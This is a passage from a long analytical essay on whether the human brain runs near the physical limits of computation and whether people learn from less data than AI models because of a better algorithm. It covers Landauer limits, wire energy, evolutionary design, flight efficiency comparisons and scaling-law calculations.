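The gap between these figures comes from several different assumptions. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a digital 8-bit multiplier contains about 3,000 transistors, and says that a chip erases about one bit each time a transistor switches. Together with the 512 erasures of the efficient design, this gives some values in between:

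| How a machine does one 8-bit multiplication | Energy |
|---|---|
| Erases only the two inputs, at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV |
| Erases 512 bits, at the Landauer limit | about 10 eV |
| Switches 3,000 transistors, at the Landauer limit | about 60 eV |
| Switches 3,000 transistors, at 1 eV each | about 3,000 eV |
| Uses 100,000 charged particles in analog | about 6,000 eV |

Cannell's figure is reasonable for a machine that throws away the full energy of every bit, as all current chips do. A digital multiplier that works this way would need about half as much energy, not counting its wires. The minimum is much lower for a machine that doesn't throw away all of that energy.

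At DaemonicSigil's figure of 0.32 eV each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would take 5 to 50 microwatts. Ten watts is 200,000 to 2 million times more. This comes close to supporting Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, which falls inside that range. He was roughly right about the physical limit, though his argument from ion pumping doesn't show that anyone could build a machine that efficient.

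Cannell replied that he had been discussing only conventional computers, which don't recover energy. He also said a machine could reach the bare Landauer limit only by taking almost unlimited time and accepting a 50 percent error rate. He has a point about time, because erasing bits more slowly wastes less energy, but he is wrong about the error rate, since a machine that works slowly enough can erase a bit reliably using little more than the minimum energy.

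### Whether wires have to lose energy

DaemonicSigil objected to the argument about wires because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could recover the launch energy when it stopped.

Byrnes objected to the tiles themselves. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reprints his example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. If a chip raises the voltage at one end over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises together, because the signal travels at a large fraction of the speed of light. No part of the wire holds a separate bit for its neighbour to copy. Since no states merge, Landauer's law doesn't require the wire to lose any energy.

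Cannell answered that his model predicted how much energy real chips use, which would be a strange coincidence if the model was wrong. Byrnes thought it was a coincidence and explained the numbers another way. A wire stores charge, and changing its voltage takes energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, cited measurements of at least 150 femtofarads per millimetre for the wires in one generation of Intel chips. At half a volt, each change takes about 37 fJ per millimetre. Only about half of all bits differ from the one before, so the average is about 19 fJ per bit per millimetre. This calculation gives a result well within Cannell's range without using the tiles in his model.

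Transistors need about half a volt to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage on their wires for convenience. By Byrnes's estimate, a wire alone could carry a clear signal at less than a thousandth of a volt. Energy use depends on the square of the voltage, so the wires use around 500,000 times more energy than they need to. To avoid this, engineers would have to invent a switch that works at very low voltage or put a tiny voltage converter next to every transistor. Byrnes thought several such devices were sound in principle but did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

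### A cable that breaks the limit

Ege Erdil, another participant in the debate, suggested testing Cannell's figure on an ordinary cable, and spxtr did the calculation. It uses 100 metres of a thick coaxial cable, the type that feeds radio antennas, with a signal at 5 gigahertz. By spxtr's figures, if 1 watt goes in, 0.094 watts come out of the far end and the cable loses the other 0.906 as heat. (The manufacturer's figure of 10.9 decibels actually leaves 0.081 watts, but this hardly changes the answer.)

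A formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives the most bits per second that the cable could carry with perfect encoding:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, here 5 billion hertz, and S is the signal power that arrives, 0.094 watts. N is the power of the random noise that heat creates in the cable. At 370 kelvin, the highest temperature the cable is built to withstand, N is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. The signal is almost 4 billion times stronger than the noise, so the logarithm is about 32 and C is about 160 billion bits per second.

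Dividing 0.906 watts by 160 billion bits per second gives 5.7 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit. The cable is 100,000 millimetres long, so each bit loses about 0.06 fJ per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 fJ low end of Cannell's range. Noise a hundred times stronger would raise the loss only slightly, and a weaker signal would lower it. The loss reaches 10 fJ per millimetre only when the input power is about 300 watts.

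Cannell objected that real copper network cables use more than this, on the order of 1 fJ per bit per millimetre. spxtr replied that those figures include the energy used by the electronics at each end. But even Cannell's own examples were below the supposed minimum, since 1 fJ is only a tenth of it.

A stronger reply is that an antenna cable is much too thick to fit on a chip or in a skull. Cannell said that his figure was for wires of the smallest possible size and that he regretted calling it fundamental. He still thought it was significant that evolution and engineers, using such different materials, had arrived at similar energies for thin wires. That may be evidence of a real trade-off between size, speed and energy, but it doesn't support the tiles, because the charge stored on a wire explains the chip figures without them.

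### The prize

Gietelink Oldenziel had offered his prize in April 2023 because he was impressed by *Brain Efficiency*, puzzled that so few people had discussed it and unable to check it himself. He promised to reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims, whether or not they were right. At the time he didn't think DaemonicSigil's post engaged with them seriously. He thought DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic machines might break the limits.

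In July, more than a hundred comments later, Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. Cannell had put up some of the money. Gietelink Oldenziel also praised spxtr's cable calculation, and said he had once given a talk on Cannell's views but was now much more sceptical of them. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, or at least needed a much fuller explanation and peer review. But he still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible.

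His change of mind is weak evidence about the physics, since he called himself a layman and gave the prizes for new arguments rather than correct ones. The cable calculation is much better evidence, because anyone can check it.

### Counting different things

In a comment on the prize announcement, Max raised a problem that better physics wouldn't solve. Cannell compares the brain's synaptic operations with a chip's floating-point operations, but these are different kinds of quantity. A chip that does a million floating-point operations per second can add or multiply a million pairs of numbers each second, while a million synaptic operations per second don't correspond to any particular amount of finished work. A person needs several minutes to multiply two long decimals and may get the answer wrong. Max put that rate at less than 0.008 operations per second.

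This weakens one of Cannell's supporting arguments. He estimates that a GPU performs about as many operations as a brain but uses 30 times as much power, and that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits. He infers that the brain must be close to the limit too. But if GPUs use only ten times the minimum power, a brain that uses a thirtieth as much as a GPU would be using a third of the minimum. This is impossible if the same minimum applies to both, so the limit for a synapse's operations must differ from the limit for a GPU's.

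The objection applies to Yudkowsky as well. His figure of half a million also depends on an assumption about how much computing a spike or a synapse does, which can't be inferred from the ions. Anyone who thinks a synapse does the work of an 8-bit multiplication will find a much smaller gap than someone who thinks it passes on a single bit.

Carlsmith mostly avoids the problem. He asks how many operations would be enough for a machine to do what the brain does, without claiming that the brain performs that many. He compares this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge as good as a steel one, which is a sensible question even though the steel bridge isn't made of bricks.

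### A limit on today's engineering

In a comment on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and that he sometimes forgot to. His critics thought the difference was important. Engineers might someday work out how to build a small enough optical link, but no future inventor will get around the laws of thermodynamics.

Optical links, for example, can carry a bit over distance with very little loss. One commenter cited research at Berkeley suggesting that an optical link on a chip could eventually send a bit any distance for about 1 fJ, or 6,000 eV. Light would then use less energy than a wire over anything longer than 6 to 60 micrometres, by Cannell's figures for wires. Cannell guessed that about half of a chip's wiring energy goes to distances over 100 micrometres, so replacing those wires might halve the total, a useful saving but far less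 than a factor of half a million.

Reversible computers could save far more. Riedel says that a known method can convert almost any program to run reversibly while making it only two or three times slower. But today's hardware loses thousands of times kT on each operation for other reasons, so avoiding erasure would save almost nothing until engineers fix those losses. Frank told Carlsmith that the devices required would be vastly more advanced than today's best technology.

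Cannell expects reversible machines to be bulky and very sensitive to heat and stray radiation. Ordinary chips correct small errors whenever they erase a bit, but errors would build up in a reversible machine, and correcting them would use energy. He suspects large reversible machines would work well only far from the Sun or in places like the dark side of the Moon.

He also argued that he didn't need to rule them out, because he was arguing only against an almost overnight takeoff on ordinary GPUs, and such a takeoff couldn't rely on hardware that nobody had built. He compared this to calculating that a bomb test won't set fire to the atmosphere, which doesn't require proving that no future weapon could.

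That is a good argument against a takeoff lasting days, but a much weaker one against a takeoff lasting years, because an AI that had passed human ability could work on low-voltage switches and reversible circuits itself. Cannell thinks such machines are decades away. He may be right about how hard they are to build, but his estimate depends on how quickly engineers solve problems, and a superhuman AI could solve them faster.

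## How good a designer evolution is

Physics allows a computer hundreds of thousands of times more efficient than the brain, but nobody knows how to build one. Evolution could still have found the best brain that living cells can make. Cannell's case for the brain's algorithms is an outside-view argument based on evolution's record elsewhere.

One reason to expect the brain to be efficient is that it uses so much energy. According to Quanta Magazine, an infant's brain uses close to half of the body's energy, more than twice an adult's share. A mutation that gave an animal the same abilities for less food would tend to spread. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist says that the brain's energy use justifies presuming that evolution has heavily optimised it for energy. He also says that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain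 computes, and he expects neurons to be very far from the physical limit.

Wolpert has firmer numbers for ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Their energy use is only about a hundred times the Landauer limit, whereas silicon computers exceed it by seven or eight orders of magnitude. But ribosomes, like the enzyme that makes ATP, are a favorable example of what evolution can do, because they are far older than brains and it has had more time to improve them.

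### Information per unit of energy

Levy and Calvert worked out where the cortex's energy goes. They define computation as combining a neuron's inputs, and communication as sending spikes down its axon and releasing chemicals at its synapses. Computation takes about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5, which is 35 times as much.

Those totals don't show whether the cortex is efficient, so Levy and Calvert calculated how many working inputs per neuron would yield the most bits per joule, counting a synapse that fails half the time as half an input. The best number was about 2,000, close to the value they derived from data. The cortex therefore seems to have about the right number of connections, given how much energy spikes and synapses use. The calculation takes that energy use as fixed, so the same neurons can still fall short of the best possible bits per joule by a factor of 10⁸.

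The size of that factor depends on what counts as computation. In an earlier analysis, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 percent of the energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of computation runs close to the physical limit. They also warned that organisms in general are not optimal, though "bits and pieces" of them can be.

A more convincing test is to increase and decrease one feature and see whether performance gets worse either way. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes such a test on the synapse that passes signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. Larger currents there would carry more information, but currents either larger or smaller than the natural ones carry less information per unit of energy. The same researchers then found this pattern in rodents at the much weaker synapses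 between the thalamus and the visual cortex. Energy also helps explain why synapses are so unreliable. According to Quanta Magazine, when a spike arrives, a synapse releases its chemicals only about 20 percent of the time.

These experiments are good evidence that evolution tuned single synapses for information per unit of energy, because they could have found that the natural currents were too large or too small. They also show that someone with plenty of energy should choose a different current size.

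### Hungry mice

Mice can change the setting themselves. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, underfed adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15 percent less. They then let the mice eat their fill so that hunger itself wouldn't affect the results, and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched a film of natural scenes.

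The currents flowing into these neurons at excitatory synapses, which push a neuron towards firing, were 29 percent smaller than in well-fed mice. Pumping the ions back out therefore took 29 percent less energy. The neurons still fired as often because their resting voltage was closer to the firing threshold and a given current had a larger effect. But random fluctuations set off more spikes. Neurons in this part of the brain respond best to lines at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they responded to a 32 percent wider range of angles. The mice also became worse at telling similar images apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored their precision.

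Excitatory currents take about 57 percent of the energy that grey matter uses for electrical signals. If the whole cortex made the same cut, it would save about a sixth of that energy. So a well-fed mouse uses a lot of energy for sharp vision, and a male that has been short of food for weeks gives up some of that sharpness to save energy. Females may not, because *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up experiment, found no significant energy saving in underfed female mice.

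The male mice clearly trade precision for energy, but that doesn't show that they are on the Pareto frontier. A badly insulated factory can also save fuel by turning down the heating. To show that mice get the best possible vision for their energy, we would need to know how well they could see with a different circuit that used the same amount of energy.

### Wiring that could be shorter

Long axons use space and energy, and most connections in the brain are short. Several early studies concluded that nervous systems are laid out so well that moving any part would lengthen the total wiring. These studies used coarse maps, such as a map of 11 areas at the front of a macaque's cortex.

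In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) used much more detailed maps of 95 areas of macaque cortex and 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They had a computer swap the positions of the parts while keeping every connection, and it found layouts with 32 percent less wiring for the macaque and 48 percent less for the worm. In *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023) did the same for 82 brain regions in each of 280 people and shortened the wiring in every brain, by an average of 21.6 percent.

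Many of these swaps would be impossible in a real skull, because a large region won't fit where a small one was. When the researchers swapped only regions within 5 percent of each other in size, the saving fell to 12.5 percent for the macaque and 3.4 percent for humans. That makes the human layout look very good, but the rule also removes most alternatives, allowing only 4 percent of possible swaps in the macaque.

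Hayward and colleagues also scored each brain from 0, the shortest layout the computer found, to 1, the longest. The average person scored 0.45. That isn't impressive, because macaque areas shuffled at random score about 0.52 on the same kind of scale.

Brains may use the extra wire to save time. If macaque areas or worm neurons connected mostly to their neighbours, they could use up to 90 percent less wire, but signals would have to pass through more stops. Kaiser and Hilgetag found that the number of stops in real nervous systems is close to the minimum. But it was also close to the minimum in networks they connected at random, so short paths alone are poor evidence of good design. Real brains do better than random networks because they also keep most of their wires short.

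The answer also depends on what researchers assume evolution is minimising. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who tried several formulas and found that the worm's real layout was closest to the optimal one when the formula used the square of wire length. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks*, studied branching in physical networks such as neurons and blood vessels. The branching differed systematically from what minimising length or volume would predict, but it matched the predictions for minimising surface area. This makes sense, since a cell has to build and maintain its membrane. But a researcher who tests enough quantities will eventually find one that nature seems to minimise.

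### The argument over adaptationism

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationism in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Adaptationism is the practice of splitting an animal into traits and explaining each as the best solution to some problem. They complained that when one explanation fails, adaptationists simply think of another.

The spandrels in Gould and Lewontin's title are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on arches always creates these spaces, but mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the pictures. Gould and Lewontin thought many traits were by-products like the spandrels, and that others came from chance or from body plans too old to change.

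John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into biology, had answered part of this charge a year earlier. He said that models of optimal design assume that nature optimises, and test only a guess about what an animal maximises and what limits it. Ernst Mayr, another evolutionary biologist, replied in 1983 that trying a second explanation after the first fails is how all science works.

Both replies are reasonable defences of biology, but Maynard Smith's creates a problem for Cannell. If biologists assume that neurons minimise something and then find that surface area fits best, they have learned that surface area is a good measure of the resources needed to build a neuron. They can't count the good fit as independent evidence that evolution optimises. The synapse experiments don't have this problem because the researchers first chose the measure, information per unit of energy, and then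 changed the currents to see whether the natural ones were best.

### Inherited layouts

Gould and Lewontin's point about old body plans applies to the human eye. Light has to pass through several layers of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it. The nerve fibres start on the inner side of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes the blind spot. An octopus's eye has its detectors at the front and no blind spot. Some biologists defend the vertebrate design because it puts the detectors next to the tissue that feeds and renews them, and because long cells guide light through the layers in front. These advantages make up for some of the layout's drawbacks, but people still have a blind spot.

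Cannell uses the same retina as an example of efficient design. He makes a similar case in *Brain Efficiency* for the first stage of the visual cortex, where neurons detect edges. Artificial networks that learn from natural images usually develop similar detectors in their first layers. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why such detectors are good at describing an image with only a few cells active at a time.

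The retina can have excellent circuits and a poor layout. Selection could improve the circuits through many small changes, each of which helped slightly. But turning the retina round would have taken many changes at once, and animals with half-turned retinas would probably have seen worse than their parents.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a plainer case of bad design. It connects the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it first runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck. In fish, the matching nerve takes a fairly direct route to the gills. As the necks of later animals grew longer, the nerve stayed looped under the artery and lengthened, and in a giraffe the detour is more than four metres. The nerve only carries signals, so it is weak evidence about the brain's algorithms, but it shows that a bad layout can last for hundreds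 of millions of years.

Slow signalling is harder to judge. Cannell's explanation, that faster signalling uses more energy, fits the low firing rates well. But neurons send signals by letting ions cross a membrane, a method inherited from the distant ancestors that people share with jellyfish. Evolution made axons faster by wrapping them in a fatty insulation called myelin, but metal wires were never among the variants available for selection, so the brain's slowness can't show that slow signals were the better choice.

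### The von Neumann objection

A reader of *Brain Efficiency* objected that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive while using almost no extra energy. He saw the mathematician John von Neumann as a clear demonstration. Von Neumann helped found game theory and computer science and did important work in quantum mechanics, with a brain that presumably used about as much energy as anyone else's. The reader added that people are the dumbest species that could have built a technological civilisation, because civilisation appeared as soon as any species was clever enough for it.

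Cannell replied that he had mentioned von Neumann only as an example of someone whose brain had learned fairly efficient circuits for arithmetic, a skill evolution never selected for. He denied that von Neumann was evidence of brains being orders of magnitude more productive. He agreed that the first species to reach civilisation needn't be near the limits of biology, but said the way to find those limits is to work out the physics and measure how close brains come.

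Cannell is right to distrust productivity as a measure. If one person proves a theorem in a week and another never manages it, the first is infinitely more productive, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much more computing his brain did. Small differences in ability can produce huge differences in results, just as a sprinter who is 2 percent faster than her rivals can win nearly every race.

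The objection still works against a broader claim, which Cannell doesn't quite make, that ordinary brains are near the limit for intellectual work. Von Neumann's brain had the same kind of neurons and ran on the same food as everyone else's, so ordinary brains could be better at mathematics even without better hardware. His example doesn't show how much better than von Neumann a brain could be.

### Albatrosses and aeroplanes

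Kokotajlo used flight to argue that an efficient brain doesn't mean AI is hard to build. Flight can also help show how good natural designs are. AI Impacts (2020) scored two animals and a range of aircraft by how far they travel per joule of energy, and by that distance multiplied by their total weight.

| Flyer | Weight × distance (kg·m per joule) | Distance (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
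| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as published | 111.7 | 1,490 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, using one battery charge a day | 4.3 | 57 |

On a measure of efficiency that accounts for weight, the albatross was about 50 times as efficient as the first successful aeroplane but less than four times as efficient as a late-model jumbo jet. AI Impacts originally concluded that evolution had slightly outperformed human engineers. In October 2022 it added the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone, and reversed that conclusion.

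The Zephyr's published score is almost certainly too high. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres of a 26-day flight by the energy in one full battery charge, although the drone recharged from sunlight as it flew. If it used one charge a day, its score would fall from 111.7 to about 4.3, and it would fall further if the sunlight that drove the motors directly were included. The albatross's score similarly leaves out the energy the bird takes from the wind, and the two are probably too close to tell which is more efficient.

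The butterfly does far better on distance alone, mostly because it weighs about half a gram. AI Impacts treats these comparisons as weak evidence, because the sample is small and neither evolution nor the engineers optimized for these measures; an albatross, for example, also has to lay eggs.

Paul Christiano compared a wider range of artefacts with their biological counterparts, and Ajeya Cotra drew on his comparisons in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her central guess was that such an AI would need about ten times as much computing as a brain. That allowance is reasonable for an early machine, given how far the Wright Flyer was behind the albatross. But comparisons like Christiano's can include only jobs that both evolution and engineers have done, so they leave out abilities that only one of them has produced, such as radio communication and growth from a single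 cell.

### Three ways a natural design can fall short

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg offer a more systematic way to use evolution's record in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Writing about drugs and genetic changes that might improve people, they ask why evolution hasn't already made a change if it would be an improvement. They accept three kinds of answer, and all three apply to the brain.

The first is that conditions have changed. Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that people tire of hard thinking because their ancestors lived where food was scarce. Concentrating takes 5 percent more energy, which over 20 days would add up to what the brain uses in a day. For a 20-watt brain that is about 400 kilocalories, which could have mattered in a famine but is now less than a large bar of chocolate contains. A machine with mains power does not need to tire, or to save energy with synapses that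 fail four times out of five.

Evolution also selects for different traits than an engineer would. Padamsey and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry fruit flies shut down the pathways they need to form long-term memories. When researchers switched the pathways back on, the flies could remember again but were much less likely to survive. Not forming these memories helps a starving fly, but it would be a flaw in a machine built to remember things.

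The third answer is that evolution can't reach every design. It can't make some materials, it gets stuck with layouts like the retina's, and it often needs more time than it has had. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, adds that genes don't encode a map of the brain's connections. Mutations mostly have broad effects, such as a bigger brain or different folds. Evolution therefore can't rewrite one small circuit the way a programmer can change a line of code, although selection can still favour brains that learn good circuits.

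These answers give fairly strong reason to presume that evolution found good designs for old abilities that mattered to survival, as long as the designs are judged under the constraints animals face. Vision is the best example. An engineer who wants a small robot to see on very little power has good reason to study the retina's circuits, but not to copy their position in front of the light-sensitive cells.

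The presumption is much weaker for science. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and modern science about 400, or perhaps 16 generations. Hardly anyone's ancestors had more children because they could solve differential equations. Cannell would answer that the cortex is a general learner, so whatever makes it good at seeing should help with physics too. It probably does, but people differ far more in how well they do physics than in how well they see. Very few people could do what von Neumann did, even though almost everyone can recognise a friend's face at a glance.

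## Whether people learn from less data because of a better algorithm

Natural selection should favour animals that learn quickly, because one that needs a hundred encounters with leopards to learn to avoid them will be killed first. People learn from far less data than machines do. A child hears 100 million words by the age of 12, or roughly 130 million tokens. Developers trained recent open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 to 300,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, over perhaps a thousand miles. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

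Kokotajlo based his repaired argument on this gap between how much data people and AI need to learn. If people need less because their brains run a better algorithm, that also supports Byrnes's view that such an algorithm has yet to be discovered. But people might need less data because they know more when they start or have bigger brains.

### Cannell's comparisons

In 2022 Cannell concluded in *Brain Efficiency* that AI had arguably caught up with people in vision and board games, but not in language.

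For vision, Cannell used ImageNet, a test in which a program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. People who hadn't practised were right about 75 percent of the time, and practised people up to 95 percent. One large network matched the practised people with about 100 labelled examples of each category. A person could look through all of them in about 40 hours. He thought this was a fair match, since the network had also learned from unlabelled images and an adult has seen perhaps a billion of those.

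His comparison for the board game Go contains a mistake. He estimated that a professional plays 40,000 games in ten years of training, and that AlphaZero reached champion level after the same number. He counted AlphaZero's 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions, but they come to 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's total.

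Cannell expected a language model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person. He assumed a person takes in 10 billion words, which is five a second for 64 years without sleep. Using a child's 100 million words instead would make the gap a hundred times wider. He suggested that children do better partly because they can connect words to things they see and touch.

### What people already know

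Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that ordinary causes explain most of the gap: prior knowledge, planning inside a learned model of the world, training techniques that developers seldom use, inborn rewards, and the brain's size. He thinks most of these save data by using more computation.

A teenager who starts driving lessons already knows what a road is and that a child may follow a ball that rolls into it. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps people play a video game. In the game, the player steers a small figure past spikes and a monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers redrew the game several times without changing its layout or its shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the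 goal.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice creams in place of spikes | 6.1 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 |

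In the last version, players died about 40 times on average instead of 3 and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The true slowdown was probably more than elevenfold, because the people who gave up were presumably doing worst.

Knowledge doesn't account for the whole gap, though. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects. A program with a built-in reward for exploring needed about 4 million in both versions. The disguise cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If removing every cue slowed people elevenfold in this game too, they would still need 120 times fewer key presses than the program. But they would still know that things fall and that games have goals. The program also used a method from 2017, and newer methods learn much faster.

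Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tried the opposite in 2021 and gave the knowledge to a program, which started with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people needed. It also learned by building explicit theories of each game instead of adjusting a neural network. The result shows that a program with built-in knowledge can learn fast, but not that an ordinary network would learn as fast with the same knowledge.

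Patel raises a harder problem for Knoche in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want to add to a model, and the model may make thousands of attempts at one practice problem. If prior knowledge is what makes learning fast, a model trained on much of the internet should learn new skills more easily than this, as an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

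Knoche points out that trained models often learn from very little. A model can use an unfamiliar piece of software correctly after reading the instructions once. But what it has learned stays in its working memory and normally disappears when the conversation ends, while Patel's objection is about skills that last.

### Practising in imagination

Model-based reinforcement learning can also save data, because the program practises inside its own model of the world. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a program that learns this way with 50,000 to 200,000 real interactions. The program predicts where a few promising actions would lead and revisits old experience as its model improves.

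On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play at each, the program's average score was 2.43 times the human level. A few very high scores raised that average, and the median was 1.29. The program beat the human score in 15 games. In *Private Eye*, a detective game where points are rare, it scored 100, while a person scored 70,000.

Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it during training. Finding one takes thousands of actions in the right order. Danijar Hafner and colleagues gave the program 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, from which it learned to simulate the game. It then practised in the simulation. It did much better than earlier programs that learned to imitate players from 100 times as much data. In a separate test, it learned most of what it needed about the controls when only 100 hours of the recordings included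 the players' key presses and mouse movements. Even so, 2,500 hours is about five months of a person's waking life.

Byrnes objected in the comments under Knoche's post that imagined practice should count as practice. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 of its roughly 40 million games against itself to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million. He also noted that people mostly take in nothing new while replaying a game in their heads, so imagined practice uses time they could have spent on real experience.

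Another reader wondered whether the brain runs simulations unconsciously, perhaps much faster than real life. Byrnes found that implausible but didn't have time to explain why.

Cannell similarly concluded in 2022 that the brain learns more from each imagined move than programs like AlphaZero do. He estimated that these programs imagine at least ten times as many positions per move as people do. The first version of EfficientZero learned from two hours of real play, but he thought it imagined about as many situations as older programs had needed to experience.

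Knoche agrees that this kind of planning takes a lot of computing, which is his main conclusion. The two-hour count matters to a robot company short of real data, but Byrnes's count is more useful for deciding whether the brain has a better algorithm. By his count, EfficientZero V2 leaves much of the gap unexplained.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to train models on less data, because finding more text usually costs less than getting a model to learn more from each page. Knoche notes that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text.

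He also describes two newer methods. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on patterns of coloured squares that changed according to hidden rules. It then learned ordinary language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Training on 160 million tokens of these patterns helped more than training on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text, perhaps because the model had to work out a new rule each time. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in the same collection. Adding those documents to the training text gave up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

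Each method reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.5 to 20 at most. Several together might explain a 100-fold gap, but not a 100,000-fold one.

Inborn rewards such as curiosity probably help too. DeepMind's program Agent57 gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped it succeed at Atari games where other programs had failed. But it still learned slowly, needing tens of billions of frames, or decades of continuous play, to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set.

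### Whether a brain-sized model would need much less data

The brain has about 150 trillion synapses. One of the largest AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. Since bigger networks need less data, Knoche thinks this difference in size partly explains why people learn from less data than AI models do.

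A formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law gives a way to test this. Hoffmann and colleagues derived it in 2022 from more than 400 language models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original team's software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data.

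With 10 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.0145 and the data penalty is 0.0366. A brain-sized model, 15 times larger, has a size penalty of only 0.0057, so it can match the smaller model with a data penalty of about 0.0455. That takes 5.5 trillion tokens, a saving of a little under half the data. Even a model with unlimited parameters would need 4 trillion tokens to match the smaller model.

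Patel makes the same argument but puts the saving from unlimited parameters at about tenfold. With the corrected coefficients, it is about sevenfold. He starts from a model with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, around 20 tokens per parameter. The penalties for limited size and limited data are about equal in such a model, so removing the size penalty helps more than in the example above, where the model has only one token per parameter and is less limited by its size.

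Both savings are far smaller than four or five orders of magnitude. The formula predicts a loss of about 4.1 for a model with unlimited parameters trained on a child's 130 million tokens, compared with 1.87 for the model with 10 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens.

These calculations go far outside the range of the experiments. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain-sized model would be about 10,000 times larger than the largest of them. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one and shows that the Chinchilla formula's errors grow three to seven times larger when it is applied far from the data used to fit it.

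Small errors in the coefficients wouldn't make the size explanation work. If the exponent for N were lower by 0.02, about its standard error, and everything else stayed the same, a brain-sized model would still need 3.8 trillion tokens, down from 5.5 trillion. The formula would have to be wrong in a more basic way for size to explain the difference. It does fit badly for models with very few tokens per parameter, as the brain has, but it underestimates their loss, which counts against the size explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unusually high, for unknown reasons.

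The formula describes transformers. Brains may benefit more from their size than transformers do, but that would itself be a difference in the algorithm. Byrnes conceded that the brain might in principle be something like an enormous language model, whose size could explain both its ability and its fast learning. He didn't believe this, but he said the story "hangs together". The calculation makes it look less plausible than he allowed.

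### Children who can't see or hear

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Knoche estimates that the optic nerves carry about 12 million bits per second of distinct information, which comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens gets about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure the child gets 15 times as much data.

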